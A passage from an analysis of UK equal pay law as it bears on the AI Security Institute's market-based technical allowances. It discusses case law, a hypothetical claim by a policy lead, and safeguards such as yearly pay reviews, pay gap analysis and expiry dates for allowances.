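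4. If the reason puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also justify the difference as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026) explains that saving money is not enough by itself to meet the last test. Employers more often argue that market forces require them to pay more to recruit for one job than for another.

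The House of Lords accepted such an argument in *Rainey v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (1987). The NHS in Scotland was setting up its own service to fit artificial limbs and recruited experienced fitters, all men, from private companies on their existing pay. Ms Rainey did the same job but had joined on the lower NHS scale. The judges allowed the difference because the NHS could not otherwise have started the service within a reasonable time.

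AISI was in a very similar position in 2023, when it needed experienced people from private companies to start a new service. That argument is weaker now that AISI has a hundred technical staff, so it needs evidence that recruitment is still difficult.

*Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993) concerned speech therapists, nearly all women, who compared their pay with that of pharmacists and clinical psychologists. The European Court of Justice held that a shortage of candidates could justify higher pay. But if a court can work out how much of the pay difference the shortage explains, the shortage justifies only that part, so the size of an allowance matters as well as the reason for it.

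The most recent important ruling is about the clothing retailer Next. Its warehouse staff earned 92p an hour more in basic pay than its shop staff, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next's appeal against equal pay claims*. About 78 per cent of the shop staff were women, compared with 47 per cent of the warehouse staff. A tribunal had already found the two jobs to be of equal value, and in 2024 it ruled that Next could not justify the pay difference.

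On 7 September 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed the ruling on basic pay. It held that the lower tribunal should have looked at why Next paid warehouse staff more, instead of why it didn't pay shop staff the same. According to the judgment's summary in Employment Cases Update's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), Next needed the higher rate to recruit and keep warehouse workers and did not have to justify leaving shop pay where it was. Next still lost on night pay, overtime and paid rest breaks, where its only real reason was to save money.

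The ruling helps employers like AISI, but it may not last. Leigh Day, the shop workers' law firm, objects that market rates can themselves result from discrimination, so using them as a defence lets the discrimination continue (*Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact* (2026)). The firm intends to appeal. The issue is also central to a claim by more than 60,000 Asda workers, which had reached its final stage by 24 November (Ingham (2026), *More than 60,000 Asda workers begin final stage of £1.2bn equal pay*).

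Leigh Day's objection has some force in AI research, where most workers are men. But companies seem to pay researchers so much mainly because they compete for a small number of people, which is a more convincing reason than a long-standing habit of paying men more.

### How a policy lead's claim might go

Suppose a woman leads policy work at AISI as a Grade 7 in London, on £61,620. A male research scientist at level 5 has the same base salary plus an allowance of £43,380, and she brings an equal pay claim for the allowance.

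She can use him as a comparator because they work for the same department, but a Grade 7 elsewhere in government probably couldn't. In *Robertson v Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2005), the Court of Appeal stopped civil servants from comparing their pay with another department's, because departments set their own pay. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may therefore give a new group of civil servants the right to compare their pay with its researchers' pay.

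Next, she has to show that the two jobs are equal work. They are too different to count as much the same. Their identical base salaries suggest that they match in grade, but she could rely on that only if a proper job evaluation covered both. There may be no such evaluation, since AISI has sometimes listed the grade of its technical jobs as "Other".

She would probably have to argue that the jobs are of equal value. She might well succeed, since advising ministers on a dangerous model can demand as much skill and judgement as testing it. But her claim could take years. In a claim against Tesco that began in 2018, the parties were still arguing in 2026 about how to establish what the jobs involved. The UK Supreme Court refused Tesco permission to appeal in *Tesco Stores Limited (Appellant) v Ms K Element and others (Respondents)* (2026).

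The department would then explain that it pays the allowance because AI researchers are scarce. AISI doesn't appear to publish the gender balance of its technical and non-technical staff, but suppose women make up 60 per cent of its non-technical staff and 25 per cent of its technical staff. That gap is wider than the one at Next, so the department would probably have to justify the allowance. If women made up a similar share of both groups, the department would only have to prove that scarcity was the real reason.

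Her claim would probably fail at this point if she compared her pay with a research scientist's. AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much as AISI does, so the department could show that it needs a large allowance to recruit them.

Her claim would be stronger against a male cloud engineer on the same £105,000. GDS pays senior developers with the same base salary at most £90,495 in total. If those developers do similar work and GDS can recruit enough of them, scarcity might explain only £28,875 of the engineer's £43,380 allowance. She could then rely on *Enderby* to argue for the remaining £14,505 a year. The department would have to show that the engineer's job needs rarer skills, or that GDS can't fill its posts at the total pay it offers.

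An equal pay claim between two technical staff could be even more dangerous. If a man at level 5 earns £115,000 and a woman doing the same job earns £105,000, the general shortage of researchers doesn't explain the difference. AISI would need to show what experience or skill earned him the extra £10,000.

To defend these claims, the department should keep:

- the original business case for the allowance
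- market pay data for each type of job, with dates
- records of failed recruitment and of candidates who refused offers because of pay
- a written reason for each person's level and allowance
- accurate descriptions of technical and non-technical jobs.

Next won on basic pay because the tribunal believed its witnesses, although none was a board member and Next produced no documents stating the board's reasons. AISI should not count on doing the same, because the people who designed its allowance may have left before a tribunal hears a claim. AISI has made its pay lead responsible for maintaining its evidence on pay and market rates, so an officer on £44,620 may be keeping the records that justify salaries of £145,000.

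### How well the usual defences work

Scarcity is the best reason for paying AI researchers more. It is a weaker reason for engineers whom other departments can hire for less. It also applies outside technology, where the government has raised pay for senior commercial specialists and uses allowances to keep some senior finance staff. If AISI couldn't find a good head of finance at £69,675, it would have the same reason to pay more for that job.

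Departments also point out that they can remove an allowance, as the Home Office can with its digital staff. But colleagues are unlikely to see AISI's allowance as temporary if AISI never withdraws it from anyone.

AISI's base salaries rose in 2026 while total technical pay stayed the same, so the gap between a level 7 researcher and a colleague who gets only the base salary narrowed by £5,835. Lewis Silkin warns that percentage pay rises can instead widen a gap until the original reason for it no longer justifies its size.

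Few people receive the allowance, which limits its cost but does little to make it fairer to the colleagues who work beside them. Equal pay law has no exemption for small groups. Small numbers can make it harder for a claimant to prove that women as a group are at a disadvantage, but that doesn't make the pay fair.

Published criteria, like the Home Office's for its Recruitment and Retention Allowance, are a better answer because staff can see what they would have to do to earn more. A policy officer at AISI can find out what a level 5 researcher earns, but not what qualifies someone for level 5.

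### Safeguards an employer can apply

The most useful safeguard is a yearly review of market pay for each type of job. AISI should compare its researchers with those at AI companies and universities, and its engineers with those at GDS and ordinary technology firms. If the evidence supports a smaller allowance for engineers, AISI could offer it to new recruits first. But it should not leave existing staff on the old rate for too long, because people doing the same job would be paid differently in the meantime.

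AISI should also analyse pay by sex and ethnicity at least once a year. Across the civil service, women's median salary was £34,580 in 2026 and men's was £37,210, but Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* attributes part of this gap to the grades they work in. AISI therefore needs to look beyond overall averages and compare the levels at which it places men and women with similar experience, their allowances within each level, and how quickly they move up. It may have to keep some results internal, because a table with only two or three people in a category could reveal their salaries.

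The analysis should cover ethnicity. The equal pay rules described above concern only sex, but an employee can bring a claim about race under other parts of the Equality Act. Departments' pay committees already have to check that Senior Civil Service pay complies with diversity law, and AISI could ask a similar committee to check its technical pay.

Every allowance should have an expiry date, after which the department must justify it again. The Pivotal Role Allowance, which is reviewed every six months, is a useful model, and the *Practitioner Guidance* provides a standard form for recording departments' reasons. Six months would be too short for AISI, whose staff need a predictable income, but two years would match the length of many of its appointments. AISI should tell staff the outcome of each review several months before any change takes effect.

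A technical career path lets people earn more without becoming managers. AISI's five levels already provide one, and the Government Digital Service wants defined progression routes for digital specialists across government. AISI should publish what each level requires, including examples of work that would justify a move from level 4 to level 5. It should also let non-technical staff who develop the right skills apply for technical posts on the same terms as external candidates.

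The head of finance would still need a separate answer. AISI could set pay for hard-to-fill operational jobs using the same kind of market evidence it uses for researchers, and pay a small allowance where the evidence supports one. Paying £10,000 for each of five such posts would cost £50,000 a year, less than one level 7 researcher's technical allowance.
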